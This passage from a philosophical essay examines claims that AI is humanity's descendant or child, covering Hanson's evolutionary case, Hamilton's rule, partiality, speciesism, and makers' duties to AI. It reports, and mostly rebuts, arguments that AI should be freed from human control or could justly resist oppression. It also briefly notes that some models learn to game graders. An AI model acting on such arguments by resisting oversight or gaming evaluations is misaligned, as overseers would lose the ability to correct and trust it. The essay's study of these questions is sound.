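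This is a good objection to the phrase "losing control of the future", and Garfinkel intends it as little more than that. He says that the outcome of an AI revolution could be much worse by our standards than farming was by the standards of hunter-gatherers, which is a separate question from whether we have less freedom to choose. One reader replied that even if humanity has never controlled its future, it could still lose the potential to do so.

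### Hanson's later worry about human culture

Hanson has since become alarmed about cultural change himself. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* summarises a talk he gave at the 2024 Manifest conference, where he said he was scared. He argued that competition between species does more than competition within them to keep life adaptive, meaning able to survive and spread, and that the same is true of cultures. The world used to have many separate cultures, and war and famine eliminated those whose customs worked badly. It now has far fewer, and peace and plenty have weakened this selection. Customs still change within the remaining cultures, but much less prevents them from changing for the worse.

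In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson projects that the world's population and economy will soon peak and decline, and that innovation will stop. Small religious groups with many children, such as the Amish and the Haredim, have been doubling every twenty years. At that rate, a group would become more than 32,000 times as large in three centuries. Hanson expects such groups to dominate the world within a few centuries, much as Christians took over the Roman Empire, and then to grow rich and start drifting too.

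This forecast doesn't fit well with his earlier one. The Amish have kept a recognisable way of life for about three hundred years, through the fastest economic change in history. If their descendants inherit the world, the people of 2300 may be much less strange to us than Hanson suggested in 2023. Their success would also suggest that a determined community can preserve its values for a long time, though the Amish do so partly by limiting their use of the technology that changes everyone else.

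His new worry also weakens the suggestion that fear of the future is mostly prejudice. In the debate with Mowshowitz, he described competition between cultures as the engine of history and asked whether we dared to throttle it. He now thinks the engine is failing. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes him as saying that he does "in fact see my culture as broken" and feels betrayed by it. Most people who fear AI are worried about survival, so he could not set his own fear apart by saying that it concerns survival and not taste.

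By the time of *Robin Hanson*, Faggella's interview with him for a podcast series on worthy successors, Hanson was warning that the present world order would probably collapse without a radical change of course, and that a more adaptive successor would replace it. The episode's subtitle is "A Successor Must be Adaptive". Some people don't mind being maladaptive as long as they achieve their other goals. Hanson replies in *Our Big Oops* that "maladaptive lineages go away", and presumably their goals go with them. He is right that values can't last if everyone who holds them dies out. But being adaptive only means being good at lasting, so an AI could qualify without having inherited anything from us. The Amish could also qualify, with no AI involved.

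## Whether descent is a reason to favour AI

Parents do far more for their own children than for other people's, and hardly anyone objects. If advanced AI systems were humanity's children, people might have a similar reason to favour them. Hanson bases his case for this on evolution, so his case depends on whether natural selection favours people who side with AI and whether that would give anyone a reason to side with it.

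### Hanson's evolutionary argument

Hanson argues in Quillette that evolution, of both DNA and culture, made people wary of strange and powerful rivals who live alongside them, but also made them favour their descendants, even very different ones. He thinks AI is triggering the first instinct when it should trigger the second. He counts culture among a person's genes and expects AIs to pass it on, so he regards AIs as our descendants and calls fighting them "a huge evolutionary mistake".

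Some critics replied that AIs have no DNA and that "descendant" was only a metaphor. Hanson answered in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* that he means it literally, as a technical term in the general theory of Darwinian selection. When things tend to cause similar things that share this tendency, they spread wherever they can, and the later things are descendants of the earlier ones. He accepts that if you kick a pebble into other pebbles and they roll the same way, they are your descendants, as are a computer virus you write, your novel, and other authors whom your novel influences. But the pebbles have little in common with you and soon stop rolling, so they aren't worth much. He says the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit more of your features, most need your support, do least harm to your other descendants, and are likely to spread widely in many circumstances. He expects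 advanced AIs to do well by these standards.

The pebbles show that descent in this sense gives us almost no reason by itself to favour something. The case for favouring AI therefore depends on the further conditions. One of these is that AI does little harm to our other descendants, and Hanson's opponents deny that it will meet this condition. An AI that displaced humanity would fail it almost completely.

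Hanson also compares creating AI to settling space. He thinks it would plainly be a mistake to stop people from leaving Earth because space is so big that settlers would eventually dominate, and might even kill everyone at home. Once both groups exist, each may have reason to take its own side, but until then both are simply our possible descendants, and evolution gives us no general reason to be hostile to one kind. He says AIs are likewise descendants, who will expand into the space of possible minds.

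He adds in brackets that some hostility might make sense as an exception, for people who expect their personal descendants to be less suited to space than other people's. Few of us can tell whether our great-grandchildren would make good settlers, but we all know that none of our biological great-grandchildren will be a language model. The exception therefore covers everyone in the case of AI, unless cultural descendants also count as personal ones.

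### Hamilton's rule

Biologists have a standard way to work out when selection favours helping a relative. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, in *Relatedness and altruism*, quotes a 1955 example from J. B. S. Haldane. Suppose you carry a rare gene that makes you jump into a river to save a drowning child, with a one in ten chance of drowning yourself. If the child is your own, they have an even chance of carrying the gene too, so on average such rescues save five copies of the gene for each one lost. For a nephew or grandchild, the ratio is two and a half to one.

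In 1964, W. D. Hamilton turned this idea into a general rule. Selection favours a social behaviour if and only if

*rb* > *c*,

where *c* is the cost to the helper and *b* the benefit to the recipient, both measured in expected offspring. Relatedness, *r*, measures how strongly the recipient's genes are statistically associated with the helper's. Suppose a mother gives up one expected offspring so that her son can have three more. Relatedness between parent and child is 0.5, and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than 1, so selection favours the sacrifice. An AI has no DNA in common with her. Its relatedness is zero, and no benefit to the AI, however large, can make up for a cost to her.

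Hanson would say that this calculation counts the wrong genes. Suppose, then, that an AI shares 60% of a person's culture, meaning that on 60% of the beliefs, habits and tastes that vary between people, it has the same version as that person. If *r* were 0.6, the AI would be a closer relative than the person's own child. But relatedness is not simply the share of traits two individuals have in common. It measures how much more they share than two random members of the population do. Krupp and Maciejewski (2022), in *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice*, give the formula

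*r* = (*Q* − *Q̄*) / (1 − *Q̄*),

where *Q* is the probability that helper and recipient carry identical copies of a gene, and *Q̄* is the same probability for two random members of the population. A model trained on everyone's text shares about as much with you as the average stranger does. If that is also 60%, the AI's relatedness to you is zero.

The table applies the formula to several cases, always with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1. The cultural figures are invented.

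| Who receives the help | What they might share | *Q* | *Q̄* | *r* | *rb* | Does selection favour helping? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Your child | DNA | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Any AI | DNA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| AI trained on everyone's text | Culture | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | No |
| AI trained mostly on your community's text | Culture | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.75 | No |
| AI trained to imitate you | Culture | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.875 | 2.6 | Yes |

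The last row shows that the rule is not biased against machines, since an AI that closely imitated one person could be that person's close cultural kin. But the systems that might succeed humanity learn from so many people that they are not close kin to anyone.

Biologists had a similar dispute in the 1970s. The anthropologist Sherwood Washburn pointed out that members of a species share nearly all their genes, which seemed to imply that selection should make them kind to every member. Richard Dawkins replied by imagining a population in which some animals help everyone and others help only their kin. Animals that help everyone benefit both types equally, while those that help kin mostly benefit other kin-helpers, so kin-helping spreads. Someone who favours AI because it carries human culture is like an animal that helps everyone, because the AI carries the culture of people who oppose AI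 as much as the culture of people who favour it.

Models built specifically for culture point the same way. Cohen, Lewin-Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation*, study a population in which people learn to cooperate, or not to, from parents, other adults and peers. If both habits pass equally easily between peers, cooperation takes over when

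*c* < *b* × *αT* / (1 − *T*).

Cohen and colleagues define "cultural relatedness" as *αT*/(1 − *T*), where *T* is the chance that one peer successfully passes a habit to another and *α* is the chance that the person you deal with is also the one you learn from. If *T* is 0.5 and *α* is 0.6, cultural relatedness is 0.6, which is enough to justify helping when the other person gains 3 and you lose 1. With the same *T* but an *α* of only 0.1, helping is not justified. The model is about people, but it suggests that helping AI would spread your culture only if the AI you helped was especially likely to learn from you. Voting for AI-friendly laws does not give your habits a larger share of the training data.

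When one habit is catchier than the other, the usual form of Hamilton's rule no longer holds. If *α* is also zero, the benefit of cooperation doesn't affect whether the habit can spread when it is rare, and a catchy enough habit can spread without helping the people who adopt it. The belief that we should favour AI might spread this way too, so its popularity would not show that selection favours the people who hold it.

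### Competition and resemblance

The calculations so far leave out harm to anyone else. *Family ties*, a study of kinship and social networks, uses a version of Hamilton's rule that adds up an action's effects on everyone, each weighted by relatedness to the actor. If your support for an AI reduces your daughter's expected number of children by one, that loss is weighted by 0.5, while any gain to an AI unrelated to you is weighted by zero.

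Krupp and Maciejewski show how much selection for helping relatives depends on where the recipient lives. In one of their examples, you help a close relative in a neighbourhood full of equally close relatives. If the recipient stays and competes with them, they lose whatever the recipient gains, so selection favours no sacrifice. If the recipient moves away and competes with strangers instead, selection can favour your help even when you lose almost four times what the recipient gains.

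This supports Hanson's analogy for space settlers, since relatives who leave stop competing with those at home. AI systems are staying, at least for now, and they need land, electricity and paid work that our other descendants could use. When an AI displaces people who are more closely related to you than it is, its relatedness to you becomes negative, and selection works against helping it.

Hanson could still point out that relatedness does not require a family connection. Birch explains Dawkins's example of a gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help anyone else who has one. Such a gene can spread among strangers because the help goes to other carriers. Similarly, fire ant workers with a certain gene spare queens that carry it, which they recognise by smell, and behead other queens. By analogy, people who value liberty might support AIs that value it too. But they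 would need a reliable way to recognise such AIs, and reinforcement learning has already trained some models to act on their predictions of what graders want. Besides, the reason for supporting these AIs would be their resemblance to us, so it would apply equally to AIs that value liberty but are not descended from humans.

Biologists still disagree about how general Hamilton's rule is. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025) derives a set of nested rules for different kinds of social effects, so the simple version may not fit every case. The cultural calculations are even rougher. According to *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020), culture is a system of inheritance only metaphorically or as an idealisation. If Nettle is right, Hanson has the bigger problem, because his argument requires cultural descent to be literal.

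Hanson's earlier work also fits poorly with his argument. In *On Evolved Values* (2021), he wrote that when selection acts on bodies together with the culture that supports them, the resulting packages must tend to favour the reproduction of all their parts. If human culture continued in machines while human bodies died out, only part of the package would reproduce.

*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a critical post on a blog about memetics, the study of how ideas spread, describes people as "menageries" of separate lineages, each with its own generations. Machines will probably inherit our ideas but not our DNA. The post therefore interprets hostility to AI as one lineage resisting competition from another, not as an evolutionary mistake. Another post on the blog, *The demographic transition revisited*, blames falling birth rates on ideas that divert people's time and money from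 raising children. Whether or not that explanation is right, a culture can flourish while its members have fewer descendants.

### What selection favours and what people have reason to do

Even if all these objections fail and selection does favour people who side with AI, that would only be a prediction about which kinds of people, or which habits, will become more common. Selection doesn't approve or disapprove of anything, though Hanson writes that it "does not approve" of favouring your own generation over later ones. A healthy man could probably have more descendants by donating sperm as often as clinics allow than by raising two children. Hardly anyone thinks he has a reason to do so just because selection would favour it.

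A commenter on *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* argued that people care about their biological descendants because of instinct and tradition, and that calling AI a descendant doesn't make people care about it or show that they should.

In *Which Of Your Origins Are You?*, Hanson asks how people can work out what they value in situations very unlike their own. Many accidents shaped each person's values, so he thinks we have to decide which influences to accept and which to reject as errors. One extreme is to accept every influence, however random. The other is to see yourself as a product of natural selection whose core aim is to keep winning at it, and to reject anything in yourself that won't help your descendants in the long run. He sees no satisfactory principle for choosing a point in between and finds the first extreme hard to accept, so he is tempted by the second.

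One reader asked Hanson to compare two futures. In one, his descendants have become small, mindless rodents that friendly aliens carry all over the galaxy. In the other, he has fewer descendants, confined to Earth, but they are intelligent. The rodents do better at natural selection, yet the reader thought Hanson would surely prefer the intelligent descendants. If so, he cares what his descendants are like as well as how many there are.

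People also seem able to hold a position in between. Someone may know that she loves her language only because she happened to grow up speaking it, and love it no less. Another commenter saw no inconsistency in calling one's values accidental and still applying them to the distant future. Hanson's preferred extreme would also undermine his reassurance to Quillette readers that AIs will inherit love, laughter and liberty. If winning at selection were all that mattered, it would be just as good for AIs to drop these things whenever they put them at a disadvantage.

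### Whose descendants they would be

Hanson tells his readers that AIs are "your descendants". A commenter on his blog asked how people would feel if they learned that all of Earth's descendants would come from one family of a different ethnicity and culture. The commenter thought AI would be similar, because almost no one would have AIs as descendants.

Most people would probably be appalled by a future in which only one of today's families had living descendants, even if that family was delightful. Everyone would be human and descended from people alive today, but all the other family lines would have ended, and it would be little comfort to hear that "our" descendants were doing well. A few companies decide how to train the leading AI systems, and most people have about as much say in that as they would in how another family raised its children.

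Hanson could reply that AI's inheritance is broader than the comparison suggests. A single family would carry on very little of what other people had made or thought, while a language model learns from millions of writers, including many who died childless, and from many more people whose sayings and customs those writers recorded. He could add that biological descent gives individuals less than they imagine. After ten generations, a descendant has on average less than a thousandth of a particular ancestor's DNA, and many family lines die out. People who take comfort in such a remote connection might also take some in a machine having learned from their letters.

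This is a good answer to the charge that AI would belong to one family, but it spreads the inheritance so widely that no one has a special claim to it, and Hamilton's rule depends on special connections. The reply also changes the parent from "you" to humanity as a whole. Selection needs competing parents, and there is no rival humanity that could lose out by failing to favour its AIs. The inheritance is also uneven, since people who write a great deal online in English contribute far more than people who speak a language with few books. An Icelandic poet and a villager whose language has never been written down could reasonably feel very differently about AI as an heir.

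### Reasons for partiality

Apart from evolution, people might have good reasons to favour their descendants. Philosophers use "partiality" to mean giving extra weight to certain beings because of a relation to them. In "Partiality", an episode of the podcast *Minds Almost Meeting* with Hanson, the philosopher Agnes Callard distinguishes two ways to favour a group. You can help your people because they are yours, as most people would save their own family first, or because you think they are objectively better. Only the first is partiality in the philosophers' sense, and an argument from descent depends on it.

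Niko Kolodny argues in *Love as Valuing a Relationship* (2003) that a relationship can itself be a reason for love. A father who loved his daughter only for her cleverness would have reason to swap her for a cleverer girl. On this view, his reason to love her is that she is his daughter. In *Which Relationships Justify Partiality? The Case of Parents and Children* (2010), Kolodny asks what makes that relationship a reason. The candidates include a genetic connection and a history of care. Adoption suggests that a history of care can be enough, since adoptive parents have every reason to put their child first.

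AI has no genetic connection to anyone. Some AI systems might share a history with people, but that would connect them to particular people rather than to humanity as a whole. An engineer who spent years training a model has some history with it, while someone whose old forum posts ended up in its training data has almost none. A man who has talked to the same AI companion every evening for ten years may have more history with it than either of them, but that is closer to friendship than to parenthood. Whether the engineers also owe the model something as its makers is a separate question.

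Samuel Scheffler's account gives more support to favouring AI, because it doesn't depend on personal ties. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine that they will live out their normal lives but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. In a second scenario, everyone becomes infertile, so nobody dies early but no new people are born. He thinks many people, even those without children, would lose heart in what they do. A cancer researcher might see little point in work that could take decades to save anyone. *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018) develops this into several reasons to care about the people who come after us, including love of humanity and a wish for the things we value to last.

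These reasons don't rest on biology, since a childless person can have all of them. AI successors might satisfy some of them. The cancer researcher would get nothing from a world without human patients, but a violinist who wants people to go on loving Bach might get something from AIs if they really loved his music rather than merely storing the recordings. On this account, shared values provide the reason to favour AI that descent was supposed to provide. Scheffler also thinks that valuing something usually involves wanting it to survive, so someone who loves humanity would not normally accept an equally good replacement.

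Bernard Williams bases partiality on membership. In *The Human Prejudice*, published posthumously in 2006, he argues that the universe has no point of view from which we must prove that humans matter. We are the ones deliberating, and "she is a human being" can count as a reason for us without further support. He imagines wise and benevolent aliens who decide that the world would be better without us. He thinks the only question left would then be which side you are on. Peter Singer replied in *Speciesism and Moral Status* (2009) that people ask the same question in wars and ethnic conflicts to make any doubt look like treason. That is a serious worry about appeals to loyalty, but even if Williams is right, his argument gives us no reason to favour AI as our descendant. A machine would have to become one of "us", perhaps by living among people for a long time and sharing their concerns.

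Even if descent did give people a reason to favour AI, human children would have a stronger claim of the same kind, because they have the genetic connection, the years of upbringing and membership of the human community. Caring about AI as a descendant could justify being pleased that it exists, or leaving it something, but it could hardly justify letting AI displace human descendants.

### The charge of speciesism

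Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970, and Singer popularized it by arguing that we should give similar interests similar weight regardless of species. When Larry Page accused Elon Musk of speciesism in 2015, Musk answered, "Well, yes, I am pro-human", according to a report quoted by Astral Codex Ten.

Minsky had gone further two decades earlier. In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"* (2026), the science journalist John Horgan recalls interviewing him in 1993. Minsky said that humans might be nearing their cognitive limits but would soon build machines that could surpass them as scientists. When Horgan objected that this would be machine science, not human science, Minsky told him, "You're a racist, in other words." Horgan looked for irony and found none. Minsky then called humans "dressed up chimpanzees" who should devote themselves to creating something smarter.

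Horgan's remark doesn't sound much like racism. He had asked what would be left for scientists to explore. Someone can want people to keep doing science without wishing machines any harm, much as chess players still enjoy a game that computers play better. Carlsmith notes that critics of racism and sexism usually say the bigot has missed something people share, such as personhood or the ability to feel. By that standard, it would be speciesist to ignore an AI's suffering because the AI runs on silicon. Refusing to be replaced by an AI is different, because giving its interests equal weight does not require anyone to die for it.

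Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, tests the charge by imagining a fleet of advanced aliens coming to kill everyone and take Earth's resources. He bets that even Page would side with the humans. He also asks whether it would have been racist for Native Americans to object to English colonists wiping them out. He answers that there are rights to life, liberty and property, and that aliens who would violate them are not as superior as they think. He would be most willing to accept AI successors that didn't replace us by force.

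The charge of speciesism also conflicts with the argument from descent, because it condemns partiality to one's own kind, while the argument from descent asks for partiality to one's children. Minsky made both arguments. Hanson comes close to the same conflict. On Minds Almost Meeting, he says that many people who worry about AI "just want to be partial" to humans, and describes partiality as the basis of racism and sexism. In Quillette, he urges people to follow an instinct to favour their own descendants. He could say that partiality to descendants is acceptable and partiality to a species is not, but he would then need a moral reason for the difference, which his evolutionary argument doesn't provide.

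On the podcast, Hanson's main complaint about partiality is that it is inefficient. He says that firms that hire the owner's relatives tend to grow less and that discrimination makes a society poorer. Callard replies that most people would still condemn racial discrimination even if the economy were already so badly run that discrimination did it no further damage. She also thinks ties to particular groups are a large part of why people want to survive at all. When Hanson says he feels less attached than others to the specifically human forms of love and laughter, she points out that he and his opponents are both just stating preferences.

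### Successors too distant to be "us"

Some people feel no more attached to the humans of ten thousand years from now than to AIs of the same period, and regard neither as "us". Hanson (2012), in *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"*, encourages this attitude by replacing "AI" and "machines" with "descendant" in a warning by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. The warning then becomes that our descendants may destroy what we value unless someone programs them to preserve it. He concludes that it hardly matters whether the descendants are machines or "biological meat". His reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, similarly divides all future creatures, human or not, into a small "us" and a big "them".

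If descending from us doesn't give distant humans a claim on us, it doesn't give distant AIs one either. Someone who holds this view can't use descent as a reason to favour humans or AI, and has to compare the two futures by what they would contain, such as whether anyone in them is happy or free.

The view also has little bearing on a succession that happens soon. A person can be indifferent to whether humans or machines exist in the year 12,000 and still care very much about a takeover in 2040, which would displace their own children and most of their friends.

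## What a parent's role would ask of AI's makers

Most people expect parents to eventually let their children run their own lives. A mother who still chose her forty-year-old son's job, friends and opinions would be wronging him even if she chose well. Several writers who call AI humanity's child conclude that its makers should likewise give up control of it.

### The case for letting go

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, made this argument in April 2000 at a Stanford conference where Moravec also spoke. In his contribution, *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (The Technium), he adopts Moravec's idea that robots are our children and asks how people raise children. He answers, "You train them for the inevitable letting go." He thinks keeping children under our control forever would be cruel and disappointing. He adds that a child can't be imaginative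 or free unless it is out of its maker's control, and that a technology's power is proportional to its ability to surprise us.

Sutton puts more weight on how little an older generation is entitled to demand. He told Patel that people shouldn't feel they should always have things their way because they were here first. He called it "kind of aggressive" to insist on the future one wants, because people want different futures and will end up in conflict. In a 2023 talk in Toronto, which Rifat summarised in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he said that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical and that some might be more like citizens than tools. He thinks AIs with their own goals could live among us, since people with different goals live together. He made an exception for some systems, such as self-driving cars.

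Hanson goes furthest, since his essay in Quillette equates full alignment with slavery or mind control. He was less categorical in 2012, when he admitted that controlling one's descendants was one response worth considering, according to *2012 Robin Hanson comment on intelligence explosion evidence*.

The charge that controlling an AI is slavery assumes that the AI has interests of its own, which control would frustrate. Descent from people doesn't show that it has any. By Hanson's own definition, a novel can be its author's descendant, but an editor who cuts a chapter doesn't wrong the novel, because it has no interests.

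Letting a child go also gives the child much less power than these writers expect AI to have. A grown daughter controls her own life, but she gets one vote and has to obey the same laws as her parents. Sutton expects the most intelligent things to gain resources and power over everyone else. A parent can believe firmly in a daughter's independence without thinking she should have that kind of power.

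### What parents do before they let go

Patel replied to Sutton by describing an ordinary upbringing. He agreed that parents shouldn't have very tight goals for their children, such as making a son president and a daughter head of Intel. But he thought it right to give them sound values, so that they behave reasonably if they come to power. When Sutton doubted that there are universal values, Patel said parents can still give their children a good education. Parents can teach a child to be honest and to refuse to take part in something harmful without first settling what true morality is.

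Sutton accepted much of this. He agreed that people might teach general principles, and added that any change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people, which he called very important. That is hard to reconcile with his view that succession is inevitable, because people can't meaningfully consent to something that will happen whatever they say.

Kelly also says that makers should train robots to be good citizens and instil values in them before setting them free, so that they can then make responsible decisions. He doesn't say how long this should take or how anyone would know whether it had worked. In the same piece he predicts that AIs will be closer to "artificial aliens" than to artificial humans, which makes it less likely that methods for raising human children would suit them.

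Berggruen, in *How Do You Plan To Raise Your Super-intelligent Child?*, also regards AIs as our children, but he wants to keep them close. He recommends instilling filial piety, the Confucian reverence for one's parents, so that AIs will "venerate us rather than slay us" and turn to their elders for wisdom and perhaps love. He calls this the best way to safeguard our species. Many societies have raised children to honour their parents, but a couple who designed a child to revere them for life in order to protect themselves would seem rather sinister.

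Moravec himself proposed the strictest control. Besides denying robots on Earth the vote, he wanted human law built into the character of each robot company. He suggested including perhaps all of corporate law, with provisions on human rights and monopolies, and clauses that make law-abiding companies act together against outlaws. Companies built this way would have no wish to cheat and would be "happy to die to ensure their legality". He thought that enslaving a human takes force and constant vigilance because people have inherited needs that conflict with slavery, but that robots built to enjoy their bondage would have no such needs. His examples from nature were the worker castes of social insects and self-sacrificing mothers.

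Moravec did propose freeing some successors. People could turn themselves into powerful machines if they gave up their legal standing as humans, including their vote and their right to live on Earth. In return they would get absolute freedom and enough money to set up a comfortable homestead in space. This is much like sending a grown child off with some savings, except that he offered it to former humans, while the robots working on Earth would remain in service.

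These writers all compare AI to a child, but they variously recommend freedom, moral education, lifelong reverence and bondage. They differ partly because a parent's proper role changes as the child grows up. Parents are right to keep a toddler out of the medicine cabinet, but not an adult child. Calling AI our child doesn't establish whether it is more like the toddler or the adult, or whether it will ever grow up as children do.

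### How making an AI differs from raising a child

Parents influence their children's characters but don't choose them. Minsky noted that people are now conceived by chance, but that parents might someday have them "composed" to a design. He then asked who should decide the attributes of our mind-children. A few companies already decide the attributes of AI through the text they select, the behaviour they reward and the principles they write down.

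A developer can't make an AI free by declining to shape it. After pretraining alone, a model will continue a cruel letter as readily as a kind one, and any further training pushes it in some direction. Parents who give a child independence are trusting a character they only partly formed, while developers who do the same for an AI are relying on one that came from their own choices, including careless ones. Hanson's contrast between a free AI and a mind-controlled one is therefore misleading, because it suggests that the AI has a character of its own before anyone trains it.

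Children are also weak while they are learning. A two-year-old who bites and grabs does little damage, and by the time he is strong, adults have had many years to correct him. Even if he becomes a violent man, he faces billions of people about as strong as he is. Parents can let go partly because humanity will survive their mistakes. One of Hanson's critics made a similar point about whole generations in the 2012 discussion, writing that people often have different values from their ancestors but don't typically have both the ability and the desire to exterminate them.

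At the Toronto event, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google said that history offers almost no instances of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. The moa, large flightless birds of New Zealand, are one instance. They died out within about two centuries of people's arrival because people hunted them for food, not out of hatred, and burned their forests.

Parents know roughly when to let go because billions of children have grown up before theirs. They know what a four-year-old understands about lying and what most sixteen-year-olds can handle, and the law sets ages for driving and voting accordingly. AI's makers have no such experience with superintelligence. An AI might be far better than any adult at mathematics and worse than a ten-year-old at noticing that someone is upset, so skill in one area is little evidence of readiness in another. Good behaviour under supervision is also weak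 evidence of readiness, because some models have learned to work out what their graders want. The philosophers Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) note in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that the comparison with parents is weaker if an AI has no childhood and is capable of mature judgement from birth.

Copying makes a mistake about an AI's maturity much more serious. Suppose judgements of maturity are wrong 1% of the time. If a million families each judge their own child, about 10,000 children turn out badly, and the other 990,000 can help to restrain them. If developers release a million copies of one AI, there is a 99% chance that all the copies turn out well and a 1% chance that they all turn out badly. The expected number of failures is 10,000 in both cases, but if the copies fail, they all fail together. The contrast would be less stark in practice, because real copies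 would diverge somewhat as they met different situations.

Copying also complicates Sutton's idea of AI citizens. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine an AI that splits into a million AIs on 1 November. On the 2nd they all vote for the original's favourite candidate, and on the 3rd they merge into one again. Giving each child one vote at adulthood assumes that nobody can do this.

### What makers might owe an AI

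Schwitzgebel and Garza have a better argument for letting go than the one from descent. They imagine an owner who builds a robot for $1,000 and spends $10 a month on its upkeep. The robot is conscious and as intelligent as a person, and it has hopes for its future. After two years the owner would rather spend the money on a magazine subscription. When the robot protests, he replies that it owes him its life and should be grateful for the time it has had. Schwitzgebel and Garza compare him to a couple who painlessly kill their son on his ninth birthday because they want to buy a boat. The boy owes them his existence and has had eight happy years, but nobody thinks that excuses killing him.

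*A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* concludes that people who deliberately create such an AI become responsible for its welfare and owe it more than they would owe a human stranger. If they also chose its features, such as how happy it usually is, they are more responsible still. The paper treats an employer's duties as usually too weak a model for this relationship. A parent's duties come closest if the AI depends on its maker and the maker shapes it as it grows, but a god's may be closer if the maker thoroughly controls its mind and surroundings.

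This argument doesn't depend on AI being descended from humanity. The maker would have these duties even if the AI had learned nothing from human culture, and someone who buys or adopts a conscious AI takes on similar ones. The duties also fall mainly on the people who make, buy or adopt the AI, or who set the rules for doing so, and they don't require humanity as a whole to make way for its AI descendants.

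In their later chapter *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), Schwitzgebel and Garza reject the kind of servant Moravec had in mind. One of their examples is Robo-Jeeves, a butler with the mental capacities of a person, who would gladly burn off his legs to make his owner smile. The philosopher Steve Petersen has argued that creating willing servants is acceptable if they enjoy the work and would still choose it after careful reflection. Schwitzgebel and Garza answer that Robo-Jeeves lacks self-respect because he treats his life as worth far less than his owner's, though his owner matters no more than he does, and they blame his makers for this.

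Schwitzgebel and Garza think it matters how an AI came by its values. They imagine Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft designed to dive into the Sun for science, which does so joyfully as soon as it wakes. Second Probe ends up with the same wish, but only after growing up, going to school with other robots and considering other lives. Schwitzgebel and Garza say that only Second Probe has had a fair chance to choose. They hold that makers must not "overcontrol their creations", and that an AI able to reflect on its values as people do should have time to explore and perhaps change them.

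Schwitzgebel (2025) goes further in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, arguing that makers should not design AI persons to be safe. He calls an AI safe if people can rely on it not to act against human interests, and a person if it has moral standing similar to a human's. His reason is that anyone with self-respect will resist, even violently, if others oppress them badly enough. He still accepts that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals might cause human extinction.

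Few good people would meet his definition of safety, though. Most adults would fight back against someone who tried to enslave them, but their neighbours can still rely on them not to steal or kill. An AI with the integrity that Patel describes could have this kind of reliability and self-respect too. But it would have to judge for itself when it was being oppressed. A person who judges this badly may injure someone before others step in, whereas a superintelligence that does so may be impossible to stop.

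Schwitzgebel and Garza concede that an AI free to change its values would be less useful and more dangerous than one with fixed values, and that it might be wise never to create an AI that deserves such freedom. Parenthood can lead to the same conclusion, since people who know they can't give a child a decent life have a reason not to have a child. Hanson argues that controlling an AI is wrong, so we need to release it, but the same premise supports not making the AI in the first place.

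The philosopher Pruss (2026) thinks that even release would not right the wrong. He argues that people make artefacts to serve their purposes, and that making a person to serve one's purposes treats that person as a mere means. He thinks this holds even if the purpose is for the AI to live its own free life, because we have no right to impose any purpose on a person's life. This argument may rule out too much, since couples have children partly for company or to carry on a farm, and few people condemn them if they also love the children for themselves. Pruss can reply that parents don't get to design what a child fundamentally wants.

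Concern for the people who already exist leads Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, to oppose creating conscious AI. Ford (2026), in *What should AI be to us?*, quotes him as saying that developers have "no right whatsoever" to create a conscious species, largely because eight billion people have not agreed to the experiment. Couples don't need their neighbours' permission to have a baby, but conscious AI could put other people at much greater risk than a baby does.

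In *Just an Artifact*, Bryson and Kime doubt that AI creates any new obligations. They argue that people feel obliged to those they identify with, usually family first, then neighbours and others who seem similar. Because we have long defined ourselves by what separates us from animals, especially language and reason, we mistakenly identify with machines that use language. Bryson and Kime suggest that makers may also identify with their "intellectual offspring" much as people do with biological ones. The creator of a program that spread across the internet in 1988 wanted it to run on as many machines as possible, which they compare to parents' ambitions for their children.

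If they are right, a maker's parental feelings are no evidence that the AI is a child. They say an AI that carries our culture deserves the respect we owe to libraries and works of art. They add that we can be "unabashedly biased" in favour of humans, who are unique, because people can back up and replace an AI.

A backup works well for a machine that feels nothing, but it does little to protect a being that can suffer. Restoring a tortured AI from a copy made the day before wouldn't undo the torture. Schwitzgebel and Garza accept that copying can matter, since the death of one of five nearly identical beings that split ten minutes ago seems less tragic than the death of a unique one. But they point out that makers could also build AIs as fragile and unique as people. Bryson and Kime explain how people could feel obligations to a machine that has no interests, but their explanation doesn't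 show that no machine could have interests.

Schwitzgebel and Garza, like the other pair, warn that people may care too much about a cute robot with no feelings and too little about a conscious AI that looks like a box. They want designers to prevent both mistakes and to avoid making AIs whose moral status is unclear. Under that policy, companies would build only plain tools or beings they were ready to treat as equals.

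### Hinton's AI mothers

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, reversed the family roles and cast AI as the parent. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he argued that people won't be able to keep AI submissive once it is much smarter than they are. According to CNN's report, the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was "a mother being controlled by her baby". He therefore wanted developers to give AI something like maternal instincts, and said, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me." He admitted he didn't know how to do this technically. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, disagreed and told CNN that AI should preserve people's dignity and agency.

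A baby has limited control over its mother. It can get her to feed and comfort it, but she decides what it eats and where it lives. It has this influence because, over millions of years, mothers who ignored their crying babies left fewer descendants. Nothing comparable has happened to AI, so its care for people would have to come from training, and it is uncertain what training instils.

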